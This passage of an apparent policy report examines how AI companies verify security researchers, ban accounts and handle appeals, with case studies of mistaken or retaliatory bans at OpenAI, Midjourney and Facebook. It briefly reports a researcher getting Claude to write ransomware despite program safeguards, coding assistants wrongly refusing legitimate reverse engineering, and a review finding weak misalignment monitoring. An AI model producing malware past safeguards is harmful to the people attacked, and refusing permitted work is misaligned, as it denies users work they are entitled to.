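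Approval is also only one of several barriers. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse and relies on them in combination with other safeguards. Those safeguards may fail too. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described joining Anthropic's program within days in April and then getting Claude to write ransomware, which the program was supposed to keep blocked. Helton thought the verification was not very robust. If so, Anthropic had reason to fear that giving explanations would weaken it further. It also had reason to improve the verification, since withholding explanations does not stop an impostor who passes on the first try.

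Giving reasons for a rejection helps an impostor more when the company allows more tries. At one application every seven days, 40 tries would take about nine months and leave a conspicuous trail. In August OpenAI officially allowed no retries and gave no reasons. These rules partly overlap, because someone who can never apply again has little use for knowing how to apply better. An organized group could still apply under several stolen identities and compare the answers. The argument against giving reasons therefore still applies when retries are limited, but a company that limits them can explain more about its decisions.

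### How much silence the argument justifies

Only some reasons are dangerous to disclose, and many refusals have nothing to do with impostors. A fixed list of coded reasons, like the one suggested for credits, would work here if the company withheld only the sensitive ones. Reasons such as "your document is blurry", "the name on your certificate doesn't match your account" and "individuals can't apply for this tier" reveal almost nothing.

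OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, which covers a different identity check, already lists common reasons for failure, including expired or blurry documents and details that do not match. Telling an applicant which of these reasons applied would give an impostor little information that is not already public. The list also includes altered documents, and a company should be more careful about disclosing that reason because it could help a forger learn whether the forgery was the problem. For that refusal, the company could use a code such as "we cannot give a reason".

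People who received this code would guess that the company suspected them. An impostor would then know that something had gone wrong, but not what. The larger worry is that a busy company would use the code for everything. The company could publish how often it uses the code, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish decision statistics for these programs.

Reason codes don't help an honest researcher when the company withholds its reason for refusing access. The company then needs a reviewer who can see the secret evidence and reverse the refusal without disclosing that evidence. Anthropic has part of this process. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, its staff can open the identity records that Persona holds to review an appeal, and it offers an appeal form to people whose ordinary accounts it has banned. A reviewer of refusals could likewise examine the confidential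 records and answer only yes or no, so an impostor who appealed would learn almost nothing.

This is still worse than a normal appeal, because the applicant has to argue without knowing the accusation. An applicant flagged for a shared payment card may have an innocent explanation, such as that the card belongs to a whole department, but won't think to offer it. The reviewer could hide a question about who else uses the card among several routine ones. This would take time, and Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are already running late. Anthropic could start with applicants who have a public record of reporting flaws, since they are easier to check and less likely to be impostors.

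OpenAI is right not to let ordinary support agents override a refusal, because impostors would keep calling until they found a sympathetic agent. That risk is a reason to send disputed cases to a small team with access to the evidence, but OpenAI does not tell refused applicants about any such team. In Specialized Access, even a senior Anthropic employee might not be allowed to see what the government knows, so a useful review would need an official with the right clearance.

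Simple identity errors need much less than this. Anthropic gives people several attempts at its identity check and says that a better-lit photo or a different ID resolves most failures. That statement covers all its identity checks, not just those for security researchers, but it suggests that most people who fail are not impostors. OpenAI has been stricter. On its forum, ryanlldridge reported failing the API identity check after submitting a screen capture of an ID instead of a photo of the card, a harmless mistake that a new photo would have corrected. The reply confirmed that this could cause a failure and added that a rejected organization can become ineligible to try again.

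The suspected mix-up in the forum case would have been just as easy to fix. Anthropic warns applicants to choose carefully between business and individual verification, and tells rejected applicants to check that they chose the right one before reapplying. OpenAI's support staff could have asked the researcher to check this too, without revealing anything about how the company detects impostors.

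OpenAI has also made errors. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, it removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts. It apologized and told those users to reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee that they would regain access. A new check was reasonable if the fault had let people through without a proper one, but OpenAI could have let them keep their access until they had a chance to complete it, unless it had some sign that a particular account was dangerous.

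## A researcher's account banned by mistake, and the numbers on appeals

A ban usually harms a researcher more than a refusal, because the researcher loses access they were already using, often along with stored work and prepaid credit. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI banned a security researcher known online as @log4j for "cyber abuse". Eleven days later it restored the account and apologized. By then the case had attracted a lot of public attention, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's appeals process contributed to the reversal.

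### The Samsung television

The researcher had been using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to help reverse engineer a 2025 Samsung television, which means working out what its software does by studying the finished product. The researcher said that the television ran an AI model that collected audio, screenshots and other data for targeting ads (Borja, 2026, *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*).

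The most detailed account of the ban is *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The researcher published the television work two days before the ban, which also froze about $500 of credit.

Most of what is known about OpenAI's side comes from two messages that the researcher posted. In the first, OpenAI said it had deactivated the account for breaking its terms and usage policies, under the heading of cyber abuse. 凤凰网 quotes nothing more specific from that message. In the second, posted on November 3, OpenAI wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. It apologized and promised uninterrupted use, but didn't mention reverse engineering or any change of policy.

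The researcher swore that they had never used OpenAI's models to hunt for malicious flaws or write exploits, and had only taken apart their own devices. Outsiders can't check this because they can't see the account's history. OpenAI apologized and admitted a mistake, which supports the researcher's claim, but it did not say what the mistake was. It is therefore likely, but not confirmed, that the television work triggered the ban.

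An OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, came close to confirming it. After the programmer Eric S. Raymond attacked AI companies' safety restrictions on October 26, Gogineni posted that blocks on reverse engineering were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". A decision boundary is the line where a filter switches from allowing something to flagging it. He added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. But his social media post was about such blocks in general and did not establish why any particular account was blocked.

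Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, found that other people who had asked Codex to reverse engineer hardware, or even their own code, reported warnings or restricted accounts, and that users of Anthropic's Claude Code ran into refusals. Koebler took this as a sign that big AI companies protect other big companies from their customers. At OpenAI, an error seems more likely, because the company's terms forbid users to reverse engineer its own services, not other companies' televisions. If OpenAI wanted to ban such work, it would presumably have said so in its terms.

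### Did an appeal or the publicity reverse the ban?

No public evidence shows whether the researcher filed a formal appeal, and 凤凰网 doesn't mention one. Borja's article appeared on October 25, Gogineni promised a fix about a day later, and OpenAI restored the account roughly a week after that. The order of events fits the view that publicity led OpenAI to restore the account.

The account's return also fits an ordinary appeal. OpenAI states on its page *The UK Online Safety Act* that it aims to finish reviewing appeals within 10 business days, and the researcher got the account back after seven. A third possibility is that OpenAI corrected its filter and rechecked the accounts the filter had flagged. In that case, the publicity would have helped everyone affected, including people who had never complained.

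Publicity probably got the general problem fixed sooner, but it is uncertain whether publicity decided this case. The answer matters a lot to researchers without a large following, who can only fill in the form.

A cybersecurity recruiter described a similar ban in the forum thread *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. The recruiter had pasted candidates' resumes into ChatGPT to screen them for jobs that involve attacking systems with permission, and suspected that the resumes had set off the filter. OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message and refused to consider further appeals. The recruiter concluded that no human had read the appeal, because other users had quoted the same sentence. That is weak evidence, since human reviewers use templates too. OpenAI may also have had a reason for the ban that the recruiter left out or didn't know about. But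 because the message contained no facts about the case, the recruiter couldn't tell from it whether anyone had reviewed the appeal.

### How OpenAI bans accounts and handles appeals

Bans at OpenAI usually start with software that searches users' activity for violations, using classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models and lists of forbidden terms or files. OpenAI also acts on reports from users.

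OpenAI's descriptions of how it handles flagged content differ. A July 2026 page, whose Italian edition is called *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, says that OpenAI's team "may review" such content. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says that trained staff assess each flagged account or conversation in context, because software can miss a user's intent. But that statement is mainly about violence, so it may not cover a researcher flagged for hacking. In an EU report on its practice in 2024, OpenAI said that the violations behind account terminations were "typically" the result of manual review, though it might also close accounts automatically after repeated misuse. A person therefore probably reviews most cases before a ban, but OpenAI doesn't promise this for every case. In the television case, either nobody reviewed the account before the ban or a reviewer made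 a mistake.

Once OpenAI decides a user has committed a bannable offense, it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, so a banned researcher can't safely continue the experiment from a second account.

OpenAI "may notify" the user with details and reasons. It evidently expects that some users will get no notice, because it tells people who have lost access without receiving an email to contact support through the chat on its help pages. Everyone else can appeal through a link in the email or a web form. OpenAI asks for the account's identification numbers and any relevant context. It says it will respond as promptly as possible, but sets no deadline apart from the UK target.

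In its report on 2024, OpenAI said that a human agent reviews appeals against terminations. In April 2026 it said that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". This wording is unfortunate because it suggests that the original decision will stand, whereas OpenAI reverses its action if an appeal succeeds. OpenAI also warns that misuse of the complaints process may lead to further action, which could discourage an honest researcher from appealing a second time.

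It is unclear whether users can appeal a second time. OpenAI told the recruiter that it would not consider any more requests. In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, a user reported an automated rejection, and a support representative advised them to submit a "reappeal" but could not give a timeline.

### How Anthropic does it, and what is known about Google

Anthropic also uses software first. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), several specially prompted or trained Claude models can monitor a conversation at once, each looking for a different kind of violation, and the company enforces its rules in real time. Anthropic does not promise in the report that a person will check a case before a ban.

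Users may get a warning before a ban. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy, sign-ups from unsupported countries and breaches of the terms of service as reasons for a ban. For API customers, warnings depend on violations across the whole account. If Ines Varga's laboratory shared one account, her harmful requests would count toward a warning for colleagues who used it for ordinary work.

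To appeal, a banned user logs in to the blocked account and fills in a form, which goes to Anthropic's Safeguards team. The same team designs and runs the detection systems, so the review is internal and not very independent. Anthropic gives no deadline for a reply and currently warns that replies are taking longer than usual.

Anthropic does better on stored work. People whose personal accounts it has banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in and export their data without asking, so a researcher could keep their transcripts. The company may restrict what they get, depending on the violation.

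The available evidence on Google is much older. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues surveyed the policies of seven companies and found an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They found none at Google, Anthropic, Meta or Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. The researchers also knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, but they withheld most of the details to protect people's anonymity.

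The survey is now out of date for Anthropic, because the company reported 36,000 appeals for the second half of that year. It may also be out of date for Google, so it can't be relied on to show what happens to a banned Gemini user today.

### Why a company may ban first and ask later

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers a hearing before a ban. That looks bad in the television case, but much more reasonable when the company suspects a user of working on a biological weapon.

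In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had cut off a group of researchers after their behavior raised alarms, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Anthropic's published procedure lets users appeal only after a ban, so the group presumably had no chance to explain itself first. The headline describes the bioweapon research only as "possible," so the ban may have been a mistake. Biologists who work on vaccines may ask some of the same questions as people who want to cause an epidemic.

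Suspending an account before a hearing could still be right even if the suspension is probably a mistake. Suppose an attacker could do 1,000 times as much harm during a week's wait for a hearing as a week's wrongful suspension would do to an honest group. Suspending first would then do less harm on average whenever the chance that the group is dangerous is greater than about 1 in 1,000, even though nearly everyone suspended at that threshold would be innocent. A hearing in advance would also warn attackers that the company had noticed them and give them time to copy what they needed.

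The same calculation gives a much higher threshold for the television. If a week's delay would let a dishonest user do only twice as much harm as a wrongful suspension does to an honest one, the company should wait unless the chance of dishonesty is above one in three. A company should therefore set a lower threshold for suspension in biology than in consumer electronics.

As in Varga's case, a good reason to suspend someone on suspicion does not excuse a slow appeal or a permanent ban. The more readily a company suspends people on suspicion, the more appeals from innocent people it has to handle.

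### What the companies count

Anthropic publishes totals every six months, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting*, last updated in July 2026. The table below adds figures for the first half of 2025 from an older version of that document, and for the second half of 2024 from Anthropic's *Platform Security*. The figures for late 2025 come from the campaign site No AI Lockout, which repeats them in *Public Data. Public Sources*.

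| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

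Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic's filters may have got worse as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more generous or better at recognizing mistakes. The mix of bans may also have changed. In 2025 Anthropic introduced its total by mentioning only usage policy violations, but in 2026 it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Someone mistakenly banned for being in an unsupported country can prove the mistake much more easily than someone mistakenly banned for bad intentions.

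Appeals to Anthropic still succeed less often than appeals to online platforms in general. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the EU's Digital Services Act. Those decisions include removed posts as well as closed accounts, so the comparison is rough and doesn't show that Anthropic makes a third as many mistakes.

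OpenAI's published figures are less useful here. Its main page for them, *Trust & transparency*, gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports in the first half of 2026, but none for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes data on moderation and complaints in separate EU files. According to the guide to those files, the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions of service. The suspension count therefore overstates the number of lost accounts, and it covers only the EU.

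Neither company appears to publish separate figures for researchers. The 42,000 people who won their appeals at Anthropic could include several thousand researchers or almost none.

### An invented example: a very accurate filter

Most of a filter's bans can be mistakes even if it classifies nearly every account correctly. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 accounts, 500 of which belong to malicious users. Its filter catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. If the company bans everyone the filter flags, it bans 450 malicious users and about 1,000 other people, so about 69% of the roughly 1,450 bans are mistakes.

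This happens because innocent users outnumber malicious ones by almost 2,000 to 1. Even a tiny error rate therefore results in more wrongful bans than correct ones, even if the filter catches a very high share of malicious users. Most of the people the company banned would have done nothing wrong, although the filter left 99.9% of innocent users alone.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 innocent users appeal, and the reviewers reinstate 160 of them. Another 45 appeals come from malicious users, 5 of whom persuade the reviewers to reinstate them. Allowing appeals seems worthwhile on these figures, but 840 innocent users are still banned, 800 of them because they never appealed. Some didn't see the email, some assumed an appeal was hopeless, and others opened an account with a competitor instead.

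A human check before the ban would help more of the innocent users, including those who wouldn't file an appeal. If the checkers cleared 90% of the innocent accounts, only about 100 innocent users would lose access. But the company would have to examine 1,450 cases instead of 245.

Having a person check every ban would be a serious expense at Anthropic's scale. At two minutes each, checking 11.4 million bans would take 380,000 hours, or about 380 people working full-time for six months, and two minutes is not long enough to understand a research project. Many of those accounts probably belonged to spammers or people who signed up in bulk, and checking them by hand would be a waste. The company could reserve human review for accounts with a long paid history or a known research purpose.

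In the invented example, 165 of 245 appeals succeeded, or 67%, which happens to be close to the true share of mistaken bans. That is a coincidence. Here are two more invented companies, which publish exactly the same statistics:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned (published) | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| Appeals (published) | 100 | 100 |
| Bans overturned (published) | 10 | 10 |
| Innocent users banned | 1,000 | 20 |
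| Innocent users who appealed | 50 | 10 |
| Malicious users who appealed | 50 | 90 |
| Innocent users who appealed and won | 10 of 50 | 10 of 10 |

Both companies report that 10% of appeals succeeded, and a reader could not tell them apart from the published rows alone. At Company A, 69% of bans were mistakes, few innocent users appealed, and careless reviewers rejected most of those who did. At Company B, 1.4% of bans were mistakes, half of the innocent users appealed, and reviewers decided every appeal correctly.

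The algebra shows why. Let *e* be the share of bans that are mistakes. Let *a* be the share of innocent banned users who appeal and *b* the share of malicious ones who do. Let *r* be the chance that an innocent person's appeal succeeds and *f* the chance that a malicious person's does. Then the share of appeals that succeed is:

```
(e × a × r  +  (1 − e) × b × f)  /  (e × a  +  (1 − e) × b)
```

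The published counts give this fraction and its denominator, the number of appeals per ban. With two known quantities and five unknown ones, many values of *e* fit the same statistics. A higher success rate can mean more mistaken bans (a higher *e*), better reviewers (a higher *r*), or reviewers who are easier to fool (a higher *f*).

Anthropic's figures suggest that at least about 0.4% of its bans were wrong, assuming that its 42,000 reversals corrected real mistakes and that most of them concerned bans from the same half-year. The figures don't give a useful maximum, because the holders of about 11 million banned accounts never appealed. Anthropic could estimate the true rate by rechecking a random sample of all its bans.

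Even an accurate overall error rate could understate the risk to researchers, who often type harmful requests on purpose. If 2,000 of the innocent accounts at the first invented company belong to people who test models for flaws, and the filter flags 10% of them, they account for 200 of the 1,000 mistaken bans. The filter flags about 0.08% of the other innocent accounts, so a researcher is roughly 125 times as likely as an ordinary user to be banned by mistake. The overall error rate is still 0.1%, which wouldn't reveal the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic could at least count bans and reversals separately for people with research credits or vetted access.

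## Researchers who lost access during critical work

A company can revoke access mainly because it disliked a researcher's findings, even if the researcher did break a rule. OpenAI admitted that it had mistakenly banned the researcher with the Samsung television, so its motive hardly mattered. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, and Facebook did not admit to a mistake when they cut off the researchers described here.

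A revocation is retaliation if the company would have let the researcher keep access had the findings been flattering. Outsiders can't observe that directly, and it is especially hard to judge when the research is on a product's flaws, because the work often consists of getting the product to do something the rules forbid. The published article then both embarrasses the company and documents the breach.

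### Reid Southen's tests of Midjourney

In December 2023 Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on films such as *The Hunger Games*, tried an early version of Midjourney's sixth image model. He entered short prompts that named commercial films, got pictures almost identical to shots from them, and posted the results on X. The writer Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his image history the same day. The Decoder's *Midjourney will "find you and collect that money"* (2023) reports that the company also removed him from its group on Discord, the chat service where subscribers made their pictures.

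Southen and Marcus then ran more tests together and published them in January 2024 in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. They explained that the first pictures did not show that a user could get a copy by accident, because someone who types the name of a film might want one. They therefore wrote prompts that named no film or character, and the model still drew Darth Vader and the Mandalorian. They then got whole film frames using only the word "screencap" as a prompt.

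In two weeks they found hundreds of recognizable characters. They did not measure how often an ordinary user would get one, and they acknowledged that examples like theirs prove only that it can happen. Other people reproduced the general effect within two days of the original report.

Midjourney banned Southen again after he opened a new account and reported more results from it. The two men count three bans in their summary, though another passage could mean four. Midjourney kept the subscription fees each time. Longpre and colleagues estimated that such suspensions cost hundreds of dollars, and added that blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Their estimate is plausible, since Midjourney's plans cost $10 to $120 a month and three lost months at the top price come to $360.

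Longpre and colleagues also wrote that the suspensions came without warning or justification. Southen is one of their co-authors, and they cite his article, so their statement does not independently confirm his account. Xfire's *Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement* differs slightly, reporting that Midjourney banned him for allegedly violating its terms but did not fully disclose what the violation was. Southen may therefore have received notice and a general reason, but no specific one.

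It is also unclear whether he could appeal. Longpre and colleagues wrote that Midjourney had an appeals process, yet they cited Southen's case as an example of suspension without an opportunity to appeal. Midjourney may have had a process but not told him about it.

### The rule Midjourney added afterwards

Heidorn archived the full text of Midjourney's August 2022 terms. They let the company ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason", limited each user to one account and ruled out refunds for the current payment period. Midjourney also threatened to recover any resulting losses from users who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property. The terms did not explicitly forbid users from trying to make infringing pictures.

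Midjourney added that rule just before Christmas 2023. According to Southen, it did so within 48 hours of his report and the ban. The rule forbids using the service "to try to violate" other people's intellectual property rights, and users who break it may face legal action or a permanent ban. Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in online terms, confirms that the prohibition was new and that Midjourney had previously mentioned legal action only for infringements that cost the company money. The threat to "find You and collect that money", which The Decoder reported as the change, was already in the 2022 terms in almost the same words.

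Midjourney had not yet written the explicit rule when it first banned Southen, so the rule can't justify that ban. The later bans are easier to defend, because Midjourney allowed one account per person and most companies would treat a new account opened after a ban as an attempt to get around it. But if Midjourney had no fair reason to remove Southen in December, it had little reason to object when he came back to finish the work.

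Marcus and Southen feared that the new rule would discourage red teaming. It is debatable whether someone who makes a picture to document a fault is "trying to violate" a copyright, and a cautious researcher would not want to risk a paid account to find out. The rule was still in Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), with no exception for research.

Midjourney's terms let it ban a user for any reason, so it did not need to prove a breach. Southen could have argued that a ban for criticism was an abuse of that power, but the terms required arbitration. Each side pays its own lawyers there, whoever wins, so the case would have cost him far more than the $360 or so at stake.

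### Others who embarrassed Midjourney

Southen told Xfire that other users had posted similar pictures and that Midjourney chose to ban him because he was critical. The Decoder's coverage supports the first claim. It includes near copies of film scenes that other people had posted on X, and its writer got pictures of Gandalf from *The Lord of the Rings* with the same kind of prompt. The coverage doesn't establish whether Midjourney later banned any of those people.

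A second critic, the independent researcher Tim Boucher, lost his account a few weeks later. He had found that the same model drew naked women when he asked for photographs of a beach party. Thalen reports in *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art* that Boucher saw no private way to tell the company. Its only email address was for billing, and its Discord group had about 17 million members. A news site covered his findings on February 1, 2024. Less than 24 hours later, he said, Midjourney permanently deleted his account.

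Midjourney acknowledged in its guidelines that ordinary prompts sometimes produce such pictures by accident, and asked users to delete them. Boucher generated many and wrote about them, so Midjourney could say he broke the guidelines. But Thalen's outlet reproduced the result with prompts as innocent as "beach party photos", so any user might have generated similar pictures.

Two critics lost their accounts within about a day of publicity, which is more suspicious than one. However, Midjourney's staff may simply have learned about both men from the news. Thalen also mentions a user who made fake pictures of politicians cheating on their wives to warn people about blackmail. Midjourney banned the user for this in 2023. A company could reasonably do that whatever the message, because the pictures showed real people. Midjourney did not reply to Thalen's questions, so its explanation is missing.

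The copyright findings also threatened Midjourney's business. Several large film studios sued it for copyright infringement in June 2025, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Aftermath pointed out that the complaint is full of side-by-side comparisons like those Southen and Marcus had published. The risk of such a lawsuit gave Midjourney a motive to silence Southen. It also gave the company a legitimate reason to stop anyone from using its product to copy films, and either motive would lead to the same ban.

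### The Ad Observatory and Facebook

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University studied political advertising with Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers installed. It copied the ads that Facebook and YouTube showed them, along with information about how each advertiser had chosen its audience. Edelson (2021), in *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy*, told a committee of Congress that 16,000 volunteers had taken part. The team compared the collected ads with Facebook's public archive of political ads and found that more than 100,000 were missing from it.

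In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Clark (2021) gave the company's side. He wrote that it warned the team in the summer of 2020, before the extension launched, that the extension would break Facebook's rules against scraping (collecting data from a site automatically). In October, Facebook sent a formal letter giving the team 45 days to stop. Edelson testified that the letter also demanded that the team delete the data volunteers had already donated. Flux (2021) reported that Facebook wanted the team to take down its results as well.

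The deadline passed on November 30, but Facebook did not act for eight months. Meanwhile it offered researchers a set of data on ad targeting in the 2020 US elections, which the New York team declined. This data may well have been more comprehensive than what the extension collected, as Clark said, but a team can't use data that Facebook selected to check whether Facebook's archive is complete. Edelson also noted that other academics had recently found major errors in the data Facebook supplied to researchers.

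On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the team's accounts, apps, pages and access to its research tools. Edelson wrote on Twitter that this happened hours after she and her colleagues told the company they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

### The privacy argument and the regulator's reply

Facebook had good reason to worry about researchers who take data. Its spokesman Andy Stone pointed out, in a post that Tech Policy Press reproduced, that the company had paid a $5 billion fine after a developer scraped data in the name of research. This was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. The settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, included a privacy order.

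Clark wrote that Facebook had disabled the accounts "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". He did not quite claim that the order required this, but readers could easily think he had. WIRED's *Facebook's Reason for Banning Researchers Doesn't Hold Up* remarked that Facebook had made it seem as though it had no choice. When the magazine asked, a Facebook spokesman said the order was not the reason. According to Lincoln Daily News's summary of his answer, the order had required Facebook to write privacy rules, and the researchers had broken those rules.

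Two days after the cut-off, Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote publicly to Mark Zuckerberg that the suggestion was inaccurate. The order allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Levine complained that the company had not contacted the agency first, although Facebook's top lawyer had promised timely communication a week earlier. He hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

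Levine wrote that the FTC's role did not include settling individual disputes between Facebook and outsiders, and he did not address whether the team had broken Facebook's terms. His letter rejected one justification Facebook had given but made no finding about the company's motive.

The rest of the privacy argument depends on whose data the extension collected. Clark wrote that it took usernames and links to profiles, including those of people who had not installed it or agreed to take part. Edelson replied that these people were advertisers, such as ExxonMobil or a presidential campaign, and that Facebook itself treats their ads as public. She said the extension collected nothing about volunteers' friends. *Facebook's ban of third-party researchers 'deeply concerning'* (Vincent, 2021) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had audited the extension and called Facebook's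 justification "wrong". Columbia Journalism Review quoted Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton professor of computer science and law, as saying that the FTC's order limited how Facebook shared people's data and did not stop users from volunteering information about what they saw.

On this evidence, the extension probably did little harm to anyone's privacy. Facebook could reply that some advertisers are private individuals, and that tolerating one low-risk extension would make it harder to act against the next. A ban on scraping is also simpler to enforce if the company doesn't have to judge each scraper's intentions. These are reasonable arguments for having the rule, but weaker ones for refusing any exception to a project that outside engineers had checked.

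### What the New York team lost

The extension kept working after the ban because it ran in volunteers' browsers and did not need the researchers' accounts. But the team lost two tools that Facebook had approved: CrowdTangle, which tracks how public posts perform, and the programming interface to the ad archive. Edelson testified that the team had relied heavily on both. She said data from Facebook had supported the team's finding that posts from sources of misinformation got six times as much engagement as factual news during the 2020 elections. The team had also used the data to identify security and privacy flaws, which it reported to the company.

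Facebook therefore stopped the work that followed its rules, while the work it called a violation continued. Facebook may have meant the ban as pressure, since a company that can't easily block an extension might take away something else the researchers want until they give in. Even so, the ban didn't directly help the people whose privacy Facebook wanted to protect.

Facebook had still not restored the accounts when Edelson testified eight weeks later. The team's lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute had asked for a formal exception for research that protects privacy and serves the public interest. Restoring the accounts later would have had limited value for work on CrowdTangle, which Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed to everyone in August 2024 (Burnat and Davidson, 2026, *The Accountability Paradox*).

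### Signs that a revocation is retaliation

Timing attracts the most attention but is probably the least reliable sign of retaliation. An article can alert a company to a real breach as well as to bad news, so an honest enforcement team would often act soon after publication. In a long dispute, any date is also likely to fall close to some provocation. If the New York team told Facebook something unwelcome every two weeks, a ban on a randomly chosen day would have a one in 14 chance of landing on the same day as one of those messages. Facebook also published a detailed defense on the day of the ban, which a large company would usually need more than a few hours to prepare. It had quite possibly decided on the ban before it heard about the January 6 study. Southen's first ban is more suspicious, since he had no running dispute with Midjourney that would explain why it acted that day.

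The best available test of a company's motive is whether it treats other users who commit the same breach in the same way. If it ignores the breach by hundreds of customers who don't complain and punishes the one who does, the breach is unlikely to be the real reason. Southen's claim that Midjourney singled him out is plausible but unproven, because nobody outside the company knows how many other people it banned for similar pictures. Midjourney could find out from its own records. Suppose 5,000 accounts asked the new model for film scenes that week. Banning 2,000 of them would suggest that Southen was not singled out, but if Midjourney banned only three, all of whom had criticized it in public, hardly anyone would believe that copyright was the reason.

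The comparison for Facebook is less clear. The news organization The Markup's Citizen Browser project also examined what Facebook showed its users. *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021), which The Markup published four days after the ban, described the two projects as similar. Edelson still listed Citizen Browser among current research efforts that September, and it had published damaging findings about how advertisers could target people by race. If Facebook left that project alone, it was neither punishing every critic nor enforcing its rules evenly. Edelson also testified that Facebook had threatened other researchers and journalists, which could equally reflect consistent enforcement or hostility to critics in general.

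A rule that existed beforehand counts in the company's favor, particularly if the researcher knew about it. Facebook has a much stronger case here than Midjourney, because it told the New York team about the rule a year before the ban and put its objection in writing. When Midjourney first removed Southen, it had only its general power to ban anyone, and it wrote the specific rule within days afterward.

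Companies that want only to stop a breach usually have milder remedies than revoking access. Midjourney could have warned Southen, asked him to report his results privately, or blocked prompts such as "screencap", which Marcus and Southen expected it to do anyway. Instead it deleted his past pictures, which protected no film studio and removed part of the record of his tests. Facebook did try milder steps, including the 45-day deadline and the alternative data. It could then have kept fighting the extension while leaving the team's approved tools in place, or asked the researchers to remove the names of any advertisers who were private individuals.

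Finally, a company's reasons should hold up when checked. Midjourney gave no detailed public reason, which is itself a failure of procedure. Two of Facebook's reasons held up poorly. The FTC rejected its suggestion about the order, and the "users" whose privacy was at risk were mainly advertisers. When a company changes its explanation under questioning, people may suspect that it hasn't given the real one. But a press office can also overstate a sincere concern, especially after a $5 billion fine.

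These signs make retaliation the more likely explanation for Midjourney's first ban, though the evidence comes mostly from Southen and people who sympathized with him. The later bans could have been routine enforcement against a returning user. In Facebook's case, the researchers kept the extension running for months after the company had told them in writing that it broke the rules, so the breach was probably a real reason for acting. But displeasure at the findings may explain why Facebook chose a sanction that stopped the team's other research. No public document shows what the people who made either decision told each other, so neither motive is proven.

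Facebook's case also shows the limits of good procedure within a company. Facebook notified the New York team, cited a rule, set a deadline and allowed months to respond, far more than Southen or the recruiter whom OpenAI banned seem to have received. But it still decided alone whether its critics had broken its rules. Someone outside Facebook could have checked the extension's code and asked why the team had to lose CrowdTangle.

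### Critics who kept their access

A list of known cases of lost access makes retaliation look more common than it is, because researchers who publish harsh findings and keep their accounts have no ban to write about. But the list also leaves out people who avoided critical work for fear of a ban, a chilling effect that supporters of safe harbors often cite.

Some companies have tolerated criticism. Marcus and Southen also produced near copies of famous characters with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 image model, which they used through Microsoft's Bing, and they report no ban there. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions at OpenAI but described its enforcement against researchers as often lax.

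The most important recent counterexample is METR, the evaluation group that had studied data on how people use Claude. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on October 20, 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had shown METR confidential examples that it withheld from the public version, and METR was able to publish that these examples led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

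In an October 2026 review, METR wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it internal data. Anthropic evidently did not respond to the October review by shutting METR out of this nearly finished project.

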